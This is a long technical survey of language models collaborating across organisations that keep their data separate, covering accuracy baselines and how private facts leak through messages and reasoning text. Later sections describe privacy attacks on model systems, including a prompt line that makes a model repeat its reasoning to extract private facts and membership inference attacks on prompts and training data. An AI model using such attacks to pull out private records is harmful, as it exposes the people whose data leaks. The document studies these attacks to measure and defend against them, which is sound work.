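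Finally, the recipient must be able to infer the evidence behind a prediction. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong describes this problem in people, who may hear that a partner's credence is now 70% and have no idea what observation would explain it. The reviewer concludes that people need to share their observations and analysis. A language model is likely to have similar trouble inferring Alice's bit from a prediction of 0.51, but it can easily use a sentence that states the bit.

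## Testing against a fair centralised baseline

Theory does not establish how close real language models come to the accuracy of pooled data, so an operator has to measure it. The result depends on the baseline, the system they are compared with. Five baselines are useful, each for a different question.

| Baseline | What it has | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Best single party | One party's model and records | Whether even the strongest party gains by joining |
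| Aggregator alone | The aggregator's model and the question | Whether the parties contribute anything |
| Aggregator with an equal token budget | The same, with as many tokens as the whole group uses | Whether the gain comes from more than extra computation |
| Simple voting | Each party's separate answer | Whether exchanging text adds anything to counting answers |
| Pooled baseline | One model with all the parties' data | Whether keeping the data apart costs accuracy |

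A collaboration can beat the first four baselines and still fall far short of the fifth, pooling. In the exclusive-or example, Alice or Bob alone is right half the time. So is a vote between them, or an aggregator that has neither bit, however many tokens it uses. A model with both bits is always right. An exchange that reached 70% would therefore beat the first four baselines by 20 points but fall 30 points short of pooling.

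Published studies tend to leave out either the pooled baseline or the equal budget. Most work on debate and voting gives every model the same evidence, so there is nothing to pool. The main studies that split the evidence report a full-information score but don't match the single model's computation to the team's. FERA's comparison with self-consistency matched the number of solutions but left out the parties' examples.

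### When every model sees the same question

*MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library of 26 ways to combine models and compares them with the best individual model in each of two pools. One pool had three models fine-tuned on different kinds of data, and the other had three general-purpose models from different developers. Collaboration beat the best individual model in 61.0% of the combinations of models and tasks, with gains of up to 25.8%.

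Separate organisations cannot use some of the best methods. In the specialised pool, Model Swarms had the highest average score, 0.729, compared with 0.549 for the best single model, but it searches for better weights and needs models with the same architecture. Sparta, which exchanges text, reached 0.707, but it also trains the models on one another's judgements. LLM Blender is easier for an aggregator to adopt because it ranks the models' answers and merges the best ones. It led the general-purpose pool with 0.694, compared with 0.582 for the best single model, but made almost no difference in the specialised pool.

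Plain discussion, in which the models revised their answers after reading one another's, did worse. It averaged 0.473 in the specialised pool and 0.541 in the general-purpose pool, below the best single model in both cases. It beat that model on reasoning tasks but fell furthest behind it on following instructions.

With the pool fixed at eight models, accuracy rose as Feng and colleagues replaced copies of one model with different models. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) changed one feature at a time in debates over logic puzzles and found that the models' own reasoning ability and the diversity of the group mattered most, while the order of discussion and visible confidence scores mattered little.

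Feng and colleagues also report that collaboration solved, on average, 18.5% of the problems that no model in the pool had solved alone. Some of those successes may reflect extra attempts. MoCo's main results include majority voting but no equal-token or pooled baseline, so they are good evidence that combining models can help but little evidence of how much keeping data apart reduces performance.

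In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured what discussion adds to voting. They took five copies of a model, held a vote on their first answers, then let them debate for up to five rounds. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with voting. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

Voting's lead with Qwen comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and that form of debate 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, voting still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded. Du and colleagues had found debate well ahead of voting on arithmetic, so the ranking varies with the models and prompts.

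Choi and colleagues explain the weak effect of debate with a simple model in which an agent treats each answer it reads as one more vote. Suppose an agent's belief amounts to three votes for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so its chance of answering correctly is 60%. It reads an answer from a peer with the same chance. If the peer is right, the agent's chance rises to 4/6, and if the peer is wrong, it falls to 3/6. The average is

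0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6,

so reading the answer has changed nothing on average. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. Voting does help, because a majority of five independent agents with a 60% chance each is right about 68% of the time.

The argument depends on messages being only votes, so it doesn't apply when a message gives the recipient a new fact, such as which treatments a plan covers.

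### Equal thinking budgets

A group of models usually writes far more text than one model, which may explain its advantage. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five group designs on questions that require several linked facts. It gave each the same total number of thinking tokens, which models use to reason before answering. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, and the best group design, debate, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6% and the best group design 42.3%. Groups did better only at 100 tokens, where the models barely reasoned.

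Token limits can also be misleading, because two systems with the same limit can use different numbers of tokens. With a nominal limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 220–290 thinking tokens as a single agent and 480–570 in a chain of agents, but the single agent was still more accurate.

Tran and Kiela also argue on theoretical grounds that an ideal reader of the full context does at least as well as an ideal reader of the agents' messages. The agents write their messages from that context, so the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does. But a reader of the full context is a pooled baseline, and in the knee example neither the clinic nor the insurer has the full context. The result is a reason not to split up data that one model could have had, and it doesn't show that one party would do better without its partners.

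Real models use their context imperfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random words, a chain of agents beat the single agent. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026), agents that each received all the merged observations and then discussed the problem did better than one central agent with the same observations. The gap was large for two of the four models. Giving the pooled information to a single model therefore does not always produce the best result, and a demanding test should also include a team whose members all receive it.

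### Tests that split the evidence

Psychologists study information sharing with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows point to a wrong choice and the facts only one person knows point to the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels and lies across a bridge. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. An agent needs both facts to see that the bridge will flood.

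Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Even the best team shows why gains over individuals are not enough. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 21.7% before discussion and 67.1% after it, while the same model with every fact scored 98.1%. A simple measure of progress is

share of the gap closed = (after − before) / (pooled − before),

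which here is 45.4/76.4, or 59%. Discussion tripled accuracy and still left two-fifths of the benefit of pooling unrealised.

The agents mostly failed to mention the facts they had. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 teams succeeded 3.7% of the time in ordinary discussion and 92.6% when the experimenters made every agent disclose all its facts at the start. Parties with private records cannot disclose everything. A more practical protocol had each agent share one or two relevant facts per round and give a reason the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds and a final vote, it raised GPT-4.1's score to 80.0%. But an agent in the evacuation example has only one private fact, so it could still reveal everything that matters under this protocol.

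HiddenBench probably exaggerates the gap that everyday tasks would show. Li, Naito and Shirado kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents usually solved it with all the facts and usually failed with only their own share. The tasks are also designed so that the shared facts point to the wrong answer, which won't always happen in practice. Still, the tasks reveal a weakness that a stronger model may not fix, because models' individual accuracy did not reliably predict how well they worked in teams.

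In *Silo-Bench*, the agents had to calculate with split data as well as share it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, divided lists of numbers and similar data among 2 to 100 agents and gave the same task to one model with all the data. The amount of data grew with the number of agents. These are the success rates, in percent, for the open model GPT-OSS-120B:

| Agents | Combining simple results, one model | Combining simple results, team | Reorganising all the data, one model | Reorganising all the data, team |
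|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 41.0 |
| 10 | 76.7 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 18.0 | 26.7 | 0.0 |

Finding the largest number is a simpler kind of task, since each agent can report its own maximum. Sorting the whole list is harder because every agent's data affects the result. The pooled model also got worse as the data grew, so its performance is not a fixed upper limit. In 37.2% of the runs that the researchers classified, agents answered before they had heard from enough of the others. In 28.6%, they miscalculated despite having received all the data. Parties can avoid many of these miscalculations by using ordinary code for the calculations.

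TeamGym comes closer to the work of real organisations. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, built problems from contracts, company filings, medical papers, software code and similar material. For each problem, they looked for a minimal set of facts that together support the answer, with none to spare. In a payroll tax problem, one such fact is that a worker called George received $5,012. They then tested eight models in three conditions:

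1. One model received all the necessary facts.
2. Each member of a team received some of the facts.
3. Each member received documents containing its facts and had to find them.

Success fell by 22.9 percentage points from the first condition to the second, and by another 19.9 from the second to the third. The total of 42.8 points overstates how much keeping data apart lowers success, because a real pooled system would also have to find the facts in the documents, whereas the single model in the first condition was given them. The fair comparison for the third condition is one model with all the documents, which Park and colleagues include only as a supplementary test.

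TeamGym also suggests some simple improvements. In one set of legal problems, raising the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, and raising it to 256 brought no further gain. On finance problems, a coordinator that asked narrow questions often received only part of what a participant knew. In a set of tax problems, some members had documents but none of the necessary facts, and removing their messages raised success from 21.2% to 68.9%. A group should therefore decide which participants are relevant to a question before asking them all to contribute.

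Separate agents can match a centralised model on easy tasks. In *GenCoord* (2026), two agents, each with a partial view, planned a transfer in a robotic work area. With correct feedback, they succeeded in all 240 trials, matching a central model that had both views. But when both systems score 100%, the task is too easy to reveal a small loss from splitting the views.

Central tests can also hide differences between models. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) compares models on 18 tasks. No pair differed clearly in performance when the models had direct access to everything, but five of the six pairs did when the models had to obtain information and permission through others. Anyone choosing a model for collaboration should test it with the information split up.

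### Separate files and the form of evidence

A data-local system often differs from its centralised baseline in more than where the files are stored. *Federated Agentic RAG for Service Policy Consultation* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate two of these differences. It tests systems that answer questions about Australian government policy in five areas, including social security, employment and travel. All of them use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant passages and a language model answers from them.

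In the central version, one agent searches all the documents. In the federated version, a router picks the relevant policy areas, and a separate agent for each area searches only that area's documents. An agent can pass on the raw passages or first turn them into a structured record of claims, sources, conditions and missing information. The scores below are averages over four models, on a scale of 0 to 100.

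| System | Correctness | Required facts in the answer | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, structured evidence | 66.7 | 45.6 | 21,100 |
| Separate areas, structured evidence | 68.4 | 47.2 | 13,400 |
| Separate areas, raw passages | 26.4 | 5.5 | 9,600 |

When both systems used structured evidence, keeping the areas apart changed correctness by less than two points. Within the federated system, replacing raw passages with structured evidence raised correctness by 42 points and cut traffic between agents to about a fifth. Someone who compared the central system with the federated version that used raw passages would wrongly blame the separation of files for a loss that came mainly from how the agents handled the evidence.

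Part of the 42 points may come from extra model calls, since the structured version made about four per turn and the raw version made one. Li, Long and colleagues also did not test a central system that uses raw passages, so their results don't show whether the same collapse would occur with pooling. The token savings come from searching fewer policy areas, which a central system could also do with the same router.

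This is encouraging evidence for groups in which a single party can usually answer a given question. It is weaker evidence for the clinic and the insurer, because the study didn't test whether agents can improve the advice by combining evidence from different areas. The study also used public documents, which the agents could quote freely.

### A test plan

The pooled baseline requires data that the parties can't pool. They can instead test it on public or synthetic records divided among simulated parties. A single organisation can also split up its own files. For instance, a hospital could give one model its clinical notes, another its billing records and a third its treatment guidelines, and compare the three models working together with a single model that has all the files. The parties can then run the other four baselines on real cases.

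A reasonable test set has 600 cases with known answers. The operator uses 100 of them to choose the prompts, the message length and the number of rounds, and keeps the other 500 for the final test. The final test should include cases that one party can answer alone, cases that need facts from several parties, and cases where some parties have nothing relevant. TeamGym's method helps to sort them by giving a model all the facts, then removing one at a time to see whether the rest still support the answer. The operator should report each group separately, because success on cases that one party can answer alone can hide failure on cases that need several. Cases that the pooled model gets wrong should stay in the set, since removing them would inflate its score.

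All five baselines should run on the same cases, along with a pooled team if the budget allows. The same model should write the final answer in each system wherever possible. The pooled model should receive evidence in the same form as the aggregator does, or the test will confound the two effects in the policy study.

The operator sets the budget by adding up every token the models read or write, including repeated messages and the aggregator's work. The pooled model and the aggregator working alone each get this total, which they can use for longer reasoning or for several attempts and a vote. The log should record actual use, because nominal limits can be wrong. Testing at two or three budget levels is better than testing at one, because the ranking can change with the budget.

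Five runs with different random seeds show how much each system's answers vary. More runs can't replace more cases, because they repeat the same questions. The operator should average the five results for each case before comparing systems, and decide in advance how to score missing answers, because that choice can reverse a finding. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) used measures of agreement that left out up to 15.2% of medical questions because no two agents gave the same answer after a debate. When they assigned those questions the worst possible values, one of their findings reversed.

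Since both systems answer the same cases, only the cases where exactly one of them is right affect the difference. If those make up a share *d* of *n* cases, the 95% margin of error for one run is roughly

1.96 × √(d/n).

In one of Tran and Kiela's comparisons, only the single agent was right on 124 of 1,175 questions, and only the chain was right on 72. The share of questions on which exactly one of them was right, *d*, was therefore about 0.17, and the single agent led by 4.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. When *d* is 0.2, the margin of error is 3.9 points with 500 cases and 10.5 points with 70.

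The parties should agree in advance on the largest loss they would accept to keep their data apart. Suppose they choose five points, and the exchange scores two points below the pooled baseline on 500 cases. The plausible range for the true difference runs from 5.9 points worse to 1.9 points better. The difference is not statistically significant, but the exchange fails the test because a loss of more than five points remains plausible. If the same result held over 2,000 cases, the range would narrow to between four points worse and no difference, and the exchange would pass.

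## Private facts that appear in the messages

An exchange that passes an accuracy test can still reveal far more to the partners than they needed. Keeping records local stops a partner from opening the files, but the inequality for Alice and Bob implies that a message can use a private record only by disclosing something about it.

Leakage is whatever a recipient learns from the messages about a party's private data or private model beyond what the task required. The insurer has to know which treatment the clinic proposes, so naming the treatment is not leakage, but mentioning the patient's divorce would be. Whether a disclosure counts as leakage also depends on who reads it. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leakage from acceptable disclosure using Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should move only in ways that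 fit the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a patient expects a physician, but not a bank's loan officer, to read their medical record.

### What the question reveals about the asker

Both sides leak private facts, the asker in its request for help and the responder in its reply. The asker discloses first, whether or not the reply turns out to be useful. In the knee example, the clinic had described the pain, the drugs and the exercises before either partner contributed anything. If it had sent the same description to five specialists and only one had relevant guidance, the other four would have learned about the patient without being able to help.

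*Loose Lips* measures how much private information a model reveals in conversation. The experiment uses ten invented people, each with an average of 147 recorded facts on topics such as health, finances, housing and relationships. One model opens a conversation on a person's behalf, for example to negotiate with a landlord, and a second model plays the landlord. Pairing each person with the nine others on 49 tasks gives 4,410 conversations for each combination of models and settings. Another model, GPT-5, labelled which facts suited each task. Completeness is the share of the needed facts that the first model passed on, and the leakage rate is the share of the unsuitable facts that it stated in full.

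In one conversation, a model applied for a loan to cover a man's adoption expenses. Over two messages, the model gave the lender five facts needed for the application, as well as the man's sobriety status, which was not needed.

Among seven models tested in six-turn conversations, those that supplied more of the needed facts also leaked more facts that were unsuitable for the task. Llama 3.1 8B supplied about a quarter of the needed facts and leaked less than 1% of the unsuitable ones. Qwen3-4B-Thinking supplied about 40% and leaked 4.0%. No model combined high completeness with low leakage. If 100 of a person's 147 facts are unsuitable for a task, a 4% rate means that four private facts leak in one conversation.

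Models can differ for many reasons, so changing the prompt gives clearer evidence than comparing models. Sharma and colleagues also ran the models with an instruction to share every necessary fact, maximise success, and share nothing unnecessary or private. Completeness rose by 16.6% on average, but leakage also rose, by 39%. Operators who urge a model to be thorough can expect more leakage too.

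Some models leaked more in longer conversations. Qwen3-4B-Thinking leaked about 1.6% of the unsuitable facts in one turn and 4.9% over six, but the rate for Qwen3-8B-Thinking hardly changed. For almost every model, leakage per turn peaked in the first or second turn, so it is most important to check the opening messages. Average leakage stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% whichever model played the other side. All the models were open, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and the strongest systems of late 2026 may behave differently.

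### What the reply reveals about the responder

The specialist network's recommendation had three possible values, so one reply could disclose at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits about its files. A justification has no such limit. Suppose the clinic asks the insurer whether a patient's plan will pay for more physiotherapy. The invented replies below show how disclosure can grow with message length.

| Form of the reply | What the insurer sends | What the clinic learns about the patient |
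|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Not covered. | That the plan will not pay |
| Verdict with justification | Not covered, because the member has used all 20 sessions for this year. | That the patient has had 20 sessions, perhaps elsewhere |
| Full reasoning text | Twelve sessions followed a back injury at work and eight were for a shoulder. The member also claims for an antidepressant, which does not count towards the limit. No sessions remain, so not covered. | Two earlier injuries, the cause of one, and treatment with an antidepressant |

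The justification is useful to the clinic, which in the original exchange could not tell a missing entry in the insurer's rules from an exclusion. A sentence about a session limit would have let the clinic check or contest the verdict, and much of what that sentence discloses is arguably necessary. The antidepressant is different, because the insurer's model mentions it only to dismiss it as irrelevant. That remark stays in the reasoning text, though a summary would probably omit it.

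### Reasoning text that repeats the record

Models often write down private facts that they then withhold. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models acting as personal assistants. Its main test has 4,160 prompts, covering 26 facts about each of 20 invented people in eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. Each prompt requests one fact and leaves the model to judge whether sharing it is appropriate. Age, for example, is appropriate for a doctor's appointment but not for a dinner reservation. GPT-4o-mini then searched the reasoning text and the final answer separately for private facts.

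Green and colleagues made three of the reasoning models reason for a fixed number of tokens. Raising that number from 175 to 1,050 made the final answers 9.85 percentage points more private on average, but the share of reasoning texts that used at least one private fact rose by 12.35 points. Two of the models also became less likely to share facts that they should have shared, by 7.8 and 3.5 points, while the third, QwQ-32B, changed little.

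The researchers had prompted the models to replace private details in their reasoning with placeholders. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% or less of their reasoning texts, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, using one in 5.4%. Depending on the model, 19–78% of the texts contained real private data. The researchers read 100 reasoning texts that leaked private data and found that about three-quarters of the leaks were plain repetition. For example, when asked for a person's age, a model would write that the age was 34 and only then consider whether to reveal it.

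Leaks in the final answers had other causes. The most common, at 39.8%, was that the model misjudged what the situation called for. In 10.9% of cases, it shared a fact simply because someone had asked, and in 9.4%, it carried its reasoning over into the answer. Withholding the reasoning text would therefore not prevent most of the leaks in answers.

Models told to send only the answer may still include their reasoning. A search for typical opening words such as "Okay" suggested that 5.55% of answers contained reasoning. Green and colleagues also added a line to the prompt asking the model to repeat its reasoning. In 24.7% of cases, this recovered at least one private fact that a similar attack on the model's instructions had missed. Parties that deliberately exchange reasoning text reveal the same material without any attack.

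In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower test on six models, including Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3. Each prompt contained one of 11 types of identifier, such as a name, job title or credit card number, followed by a request for it. They counted any reappearance of the identifier in the reasoning steps or the answer as a leak. Across 100 tests for each model and type, leakage averaged 52.3% for direct requests and 86.3% for requests that included step-by-step reasoning.

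Every model leaked more private information when it wrote out its steps. The average leakage rate rose from 16.8% to 63.7% for o3, which leaked the least, and from 92.5% to 99.5% for Mixtral, which leaked the most. Llama 3.3 revealed social security numbers in response to 4% of direct requests and all step-by-step ones. With step-by-step prompts, leakage was lower for more sensitive identifiers, at 55.0% for social security and credit card numbers compared with 98.3% for mild details such as names.

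Some of the increase may come from the wording of the step-by-step prompt. It also told the model to recall the earlier conversation and fill in a field for the final answer, which strongly encourages it to produce the identifier. The experiment is better evidence of how easily a partner can extract an identifier by asking for the steps than of how often ordinary collaboration leaks one.

Shortening the reasoning offered little protection in these tests. Ahrend and colleagues allowed five models between 0 and 1,035 reasoning tokens. For most of them, leakage rose between 0 and 138 tokens and then levelled off, at above 90% for Mixtral and Qwen3. Leakage from o3 instead rose from almost nothing at 138 tokens to 53% at 1,035. The researchers attribute o3's lower leakage at the smaller limits to those limits cutting off replies before the model had finished.

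### Conclusions that no single file contains

A party's model may also infer something sensitive that none of its files states. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that prepares an expense report for a user's manager. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, the calendar shows a lunch, the contact list identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes a query about non-compete clauses. The report needs only the charge, but the assistant also includes the inference that the user may be looking for another job.

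The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in which a model chooses among six tools, reads the results and writes an answer. Each task requires two to five of the tool results, which together support a sensitive conclusion that none supports alone. An answer counts as a leak if it states or clearly implies that conclusion. With reasoning switched off, six models completed 98.0% of the tasks and leaked in 88.6%.

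Qiao and colleagues then switched reasoning on for the four models that had this option and showed their reasoning text. Leakage in the final answers fell from 89.4% to 81.4%, and the completion rate stayed at about 98%. The reasoning text leaked in 82.4% of cases. The two did not always leak together:

| Where the conclusion appeared | Cases out of 4,000 |
|---|---|
| Both the reasoning text and the answer | 2,855 |
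| Only the reasoning text | 440 |
| Only the answer | 402 |
| Neither | 303 |

A party that sent only its answers would have leaked in 81.4% of these cases, and one that also sent the reasoning text would have leaked in 92.4%. Whether answers or reasoning texts leaked more often varied by model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaked in 90.4% of its reasoning texts and 79.3% of its answers, while Gemini 3.5 Flash leaked in 67.7% of its reasoning texts and 80.8% of its answers.

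In one example, a model revealed private details that its task didn't require. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B each checked whether two records in a background review matched, using identical files. Both reported a match. GPT-5.4 added that it had no details of the underlying events, while Qwen3-32B explained that a code in the records referred to custody and a court outcome.

These percentages do not estimate how often assistants leak in everyday use, because every task was designed to contain a sensitive conclusion. The labels for completion and leakage are also imperfect. Language models assigned them, and human reviewers agreed with them 90.3% of the time when checking 30% of the benchmark.

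### Why the measurements seem to disagree

Reasoning appears to reduce leakage in some of these experiments and increase it in others. Differences in definitions explain much of this conflict.

| Study | What counts as a leak | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Green and colleagues | A private fact, counted separately in the reasoning text and the answer | With longer reasoning, answers 9.85 points more private, but private facts in 12.35 points more of the reasoning texts |
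| Ahrend and colleagues | An identifier copied from the prompt into the steps or the answer | Up from 52.3% to 86.3% |
| Qiao and colleagues | A sensitive conclusion, stated or clearly implied | Answers down from 89.4% to 81.4%; reasoning text at 82.4% |
| Sharma and colleagues | An unsuitable fact stated in full during a conversation | Up from 1.8% to 2.2% for Qwen3-8B; unclear for the 4B pair |

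If a model writes a phone number in its reasoning steps but declines to reveal it in its answer, Ahrend and colleagues record a leak, while Green and colleagues record a leak in the reasoning and a safe answer. The two results are compatible, and which one matters to a party depends on whether that party sends its reasoning steps.

The definitions also explain why the rates range from 2% to nearly 90%. Qiao and colleagues check whether the model revealed one planted conclusion, whereas Sharma and colleagues divide the number of leaked facts by the number of unsuitable facts the model could have mentioned. A model that disclosed one of 100 private facts in every conversation would have a leakage rate of only 1% by the second measure.

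The results still differ on how reasoning affects final messages. Longer reasoning made two of the three models tested for length in *Leaky Thoughts* share less of everything, including the facts they should have shared. In *Loose Lips*, reasoning made Qwen3-8B share more of everything. Its leakage rose, and its completeness rose from 27.8% to 33.0%. Reasoning seems to have changed how much these models shared more than how well they chose what to share. Qiao and colleagues' result is more encouraging because leakage fell while completion held steady, but four in five answers still leaked.

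*Loose Lips* reports a leakage rate of 4.0% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the reasoning model in its smaller pair, but gives both 3.6% and 4.7% for the non-reasoning counterpart, so it is unclear whether leakage was slightly higher or lower with reasoning. Sharma and colleagues conclude from this pair that reasoning mode alone does not determine leakage. *Leaky Thoughts* supports that view. In its main test, all four reasoning models derived from Qwen 2.5 32B gave answers that were less private than the original model's, one of them by 27 points, even though longer reasoning made answers more private in the models tested for length. A party cannot use the fact that a model reasons to predict how much it will leak, so the party has to test the model it plans to use.

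### What a scan for identifiers finds

The usual check on outgoing text is a scan for identifiers. The simplest scan looks for patterns, such as the "@" in an e-mail address or a run of 12 to 19 digits in a card number. Named-entity recognition uses a trained model to mark names, such as those of people, organisations and places. A third option is to ask a language model whether the text reveals anything private.

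Ahrend and colleagues compared these methods on the text from their own experiment. Pattern rules found 41% of the leaks, GLiNER2, a small entity-recognition model, found 56%, and Claude Opus acting as a judge found 85%. The rules had no patterns for names, job titles, companies or a person's sex.

A scanner's average score can hide poor performance on one model's text. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to dangerous identifiers, the Opus judge scored above 0.99 on text from Llama and Mixtral but only 0.256 on text from DeepSeek-R1. GLiNER2 never scored below 0.619 and had the highest average, 0.841, because it was better at finding card and social security numbers. An operator should therefore test a scanner on text from the model whose messages it will check. These scores came from an easy test, since every leak was an exact copy of something in the prompt.

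Most private facts are not identifiers, so a scan for identifiers can miss them. Wang and colleagues, who developed FERA, audited its reasoning text with named-entity recognition. A reviewer objected that this may overlook memorised facts, field-specific sensitive attributes, and private examples that a recipient could reconstruct. They agreed that the scan mainly detects explicit identifiers and promised to describe its limits more cautiously.

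The insurer's invented reasoning text mentions a back injury at work and an antidepressant, but no name, number, date or address, so a scan for identifiers would not flag it. The clinic already knows whose case it is discussing, so omitting the name does not keep the antidepressant secret. Identifiers matter more when the text goes to someone who does not know the patient, as when the insurer forwards the clinic's description to the specialist.

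A stronger audit starts from the private record instead of the message. Yang and colleagues did this for FederatedSkill, the system where agents share edits to a skill library. They had a language model list the sensitive items in an agent's full working record, leaving out vocabulary the task needed, and looked for each item in the text that left the agent. An item counted as leaked if it appeared exactly or if two judge models from different providers both classified it as revealed by the text.

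| Text examined | Sensitive items revealed |
|---|---|
| Simple summary of the agent's work | 52.0% |
| Public description of the task | 22.5% |
| Edit sent to the aggregator | 5.1% |
| Merged edit sent to all parties | 0.09% |

Summarising alone left half of the sensitive items in place, so shortening a message does not necessarily remove its private facts. The aggregator sees far more than the other parties do, as the gap between the last two rows shows. The second row is a reason for caution about the measure, because more than a fifth of the "sensitive" items could be read or inferred from a description that was already public.

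A low score on this audit does not guarantee privacy. The traces in Federation over Text can meet the same standard, according to Yao and colleagues, even though file names in them can give away a task's topic. The audit searches only for a list of names, paths and values, so it cannot detect the subject of the work or a diagnosis that a reader could guess.

A party can build a better list from its own test records. For each case, it marks which facts the recipient needs, already knows, or should not learn. It also adds a few distinctive invented facts that are irrelevant to the task, such as a latex allergy in a question about insurance cover. A person and a language model then read only the outgoing message and write down every fact about the patient that they can state or guess. Scoring the question and the reply separately shows which side reveals too much, and scoring the reasoning text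 separately from the answer shows what else the reasoning reveals. This method checks one exchange at a time, so it will miss facts that a recipient can learn only by combining many messages.

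## Facts inferred from patterns and combinations of messages

Suppose a clinic sends an insurer three messages about one knee patient over two months. It asks first about replacing anti-inflammatory drugs with paracetamol, then about postponing an X-ray, and finally about moving an operation to the autumn. None of the messages mentions a pregnancy, but someone who reads all three may suspect one. The insurer can connect them because they carry the same pseudonymous token. A recipient can also infer unstated facts from a single message, because what a model has read before may affect how it writes.

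### Detecting whether a record was used

Membership inference, which Abourayya and colleagues used to look for training records in FedCT, can also reveal whether a record was in a model's prompt. The attacker usually has a copy of the record already and wants to know whether the other party used it. That fact alone can be sensitive. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) gives the example of a medical tool for one disease, where anyone who learns that a person's clinical notes are in the tool also learns the diagnosis.

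An attack gives each record a score and flags the records above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of used records that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unused records that it flags. Researchers often fix the false positive rate at 1% or 5% and report the resulting true positive rate. Random guessing would give the same figure for both.

The false positive rate has to be low because most records an attacker tests will not be members. Suppose an attacker tests 2,000 people, of whom 100 are in the clinic's files, and correctly flags 25 of those 100. With a false positive rate of 5%, the attack also flags 95 of the other 1,900 people, so only 21% of the people it flags are in the files. With a rate of 1%, it wrongly flags 19 people, and the share rises to 57%.

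### Recall and inference in reasoning text

In *When Reasoning Leaks Membership*, Hu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's reasoning text reveals that a passage was in its training data. They showed four reasoning models passages from books and research papers and asked whether the model had seen the passage before, where it came from and what the next word was. On familiar passages, the reasoning read like recall. For example, given a passage about the Mock Turtle, Claude Sonnet 4 recalled what happens next in that chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. On unfamiliar passages, the models hesitated more and inferred a likely continuation.

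Counting words such as "hmm" and "wait" did not reliably measure this difference. The researchers instead used a sentence encoder to place each reasoning text on a line, with reasoning about proverbs that the models know by heart at one end and reasoning about vague invented sentences with no obvious ending at the other. The closer a text was to the proverb end, the more likely they considered the passage to have been in the training data.

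At a false positive rate of 5%, this method found an average of 25.0% of the member passages from books and 18.3% of those from papers. Reasoning text gave a stronger signal than answers did. With Claude Sonnet 4, the method found 22.0% of the book passages from the reasoning text but 11.9% from the answers alone. For papers, the figures were 18.9% and 8.7%.

Summarising the reasoning may weaken the signal, but a party cannot assume that a summary hides membership. In a small test with 100 member passages and 100 others, shortening Claude's reasoning to a few sentences cut the true positive rate from 33% to 5%, the level of guessing. Overall accuracy fell much less, so some signal remained. GPT-5 mini provides only a summary of its reasoning, yet the attack still found 27.0% of the book passages, though only 7.6% of the paper passages.

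These figures may overstate the risk. Every non-member passage came from a work published after May 2025, while the presumed members were older, so the method may partly detect a text's age. Hu and colleagues also had to infer which texts were in the closed models' training data. Their prompt asked the models directly to recall the source, which ordinary messages between parties would seldom do.

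A party that has fine-tuned a model on private records could run a cleaner test by writing 400 invented records, adding a random half to a test model's training data, and checking whether the model's messages differ between the two halves. Any difference beyond chance would come from membership in the training data, because the two halves are otherwise alike.

### Private examples in the prompt

Fed-ICL and FERA put private examples in a model's prompt. Kulkarni and colleagues suspected that recent text in a prompt would be easier to detect than old training data. They tested a service that answers questions about a document the user supplies. For each question, the service retrieves the most similar solved example from a private collection and adds it to the prompt.

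This kind of retrieval makes the service more useful but also easier to attack. If the service picked one example at random from 10,000, each record would enter the prompt once in 10,000 questions on average. A service that picks the closest match will usually retrieve a record whenever someone asks about it, even in different words.

One attack needs only the service's answers. The attacker asks about a document but supplies only part of it. If the answer contains information from the missing part, the model probably had the full text in its prompt. With paraphrased documents and a false positive rate of 1%, this attack identified 12.2–26.5% of the documents that were in the prompt across three datasets with Gemma 2B, a small open model, and 7.2–36.3% with the smaller Pythia 1.4B.

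With the larger Gemma 7B, the same attack found only 2.0–3.7%. But a second attack, which uses another model to estimate the probability that the service's model assigns to each word, found 19.7–63.9%. That attack depends on the service completing unfinished text one token at a time, which an operator can prevent.

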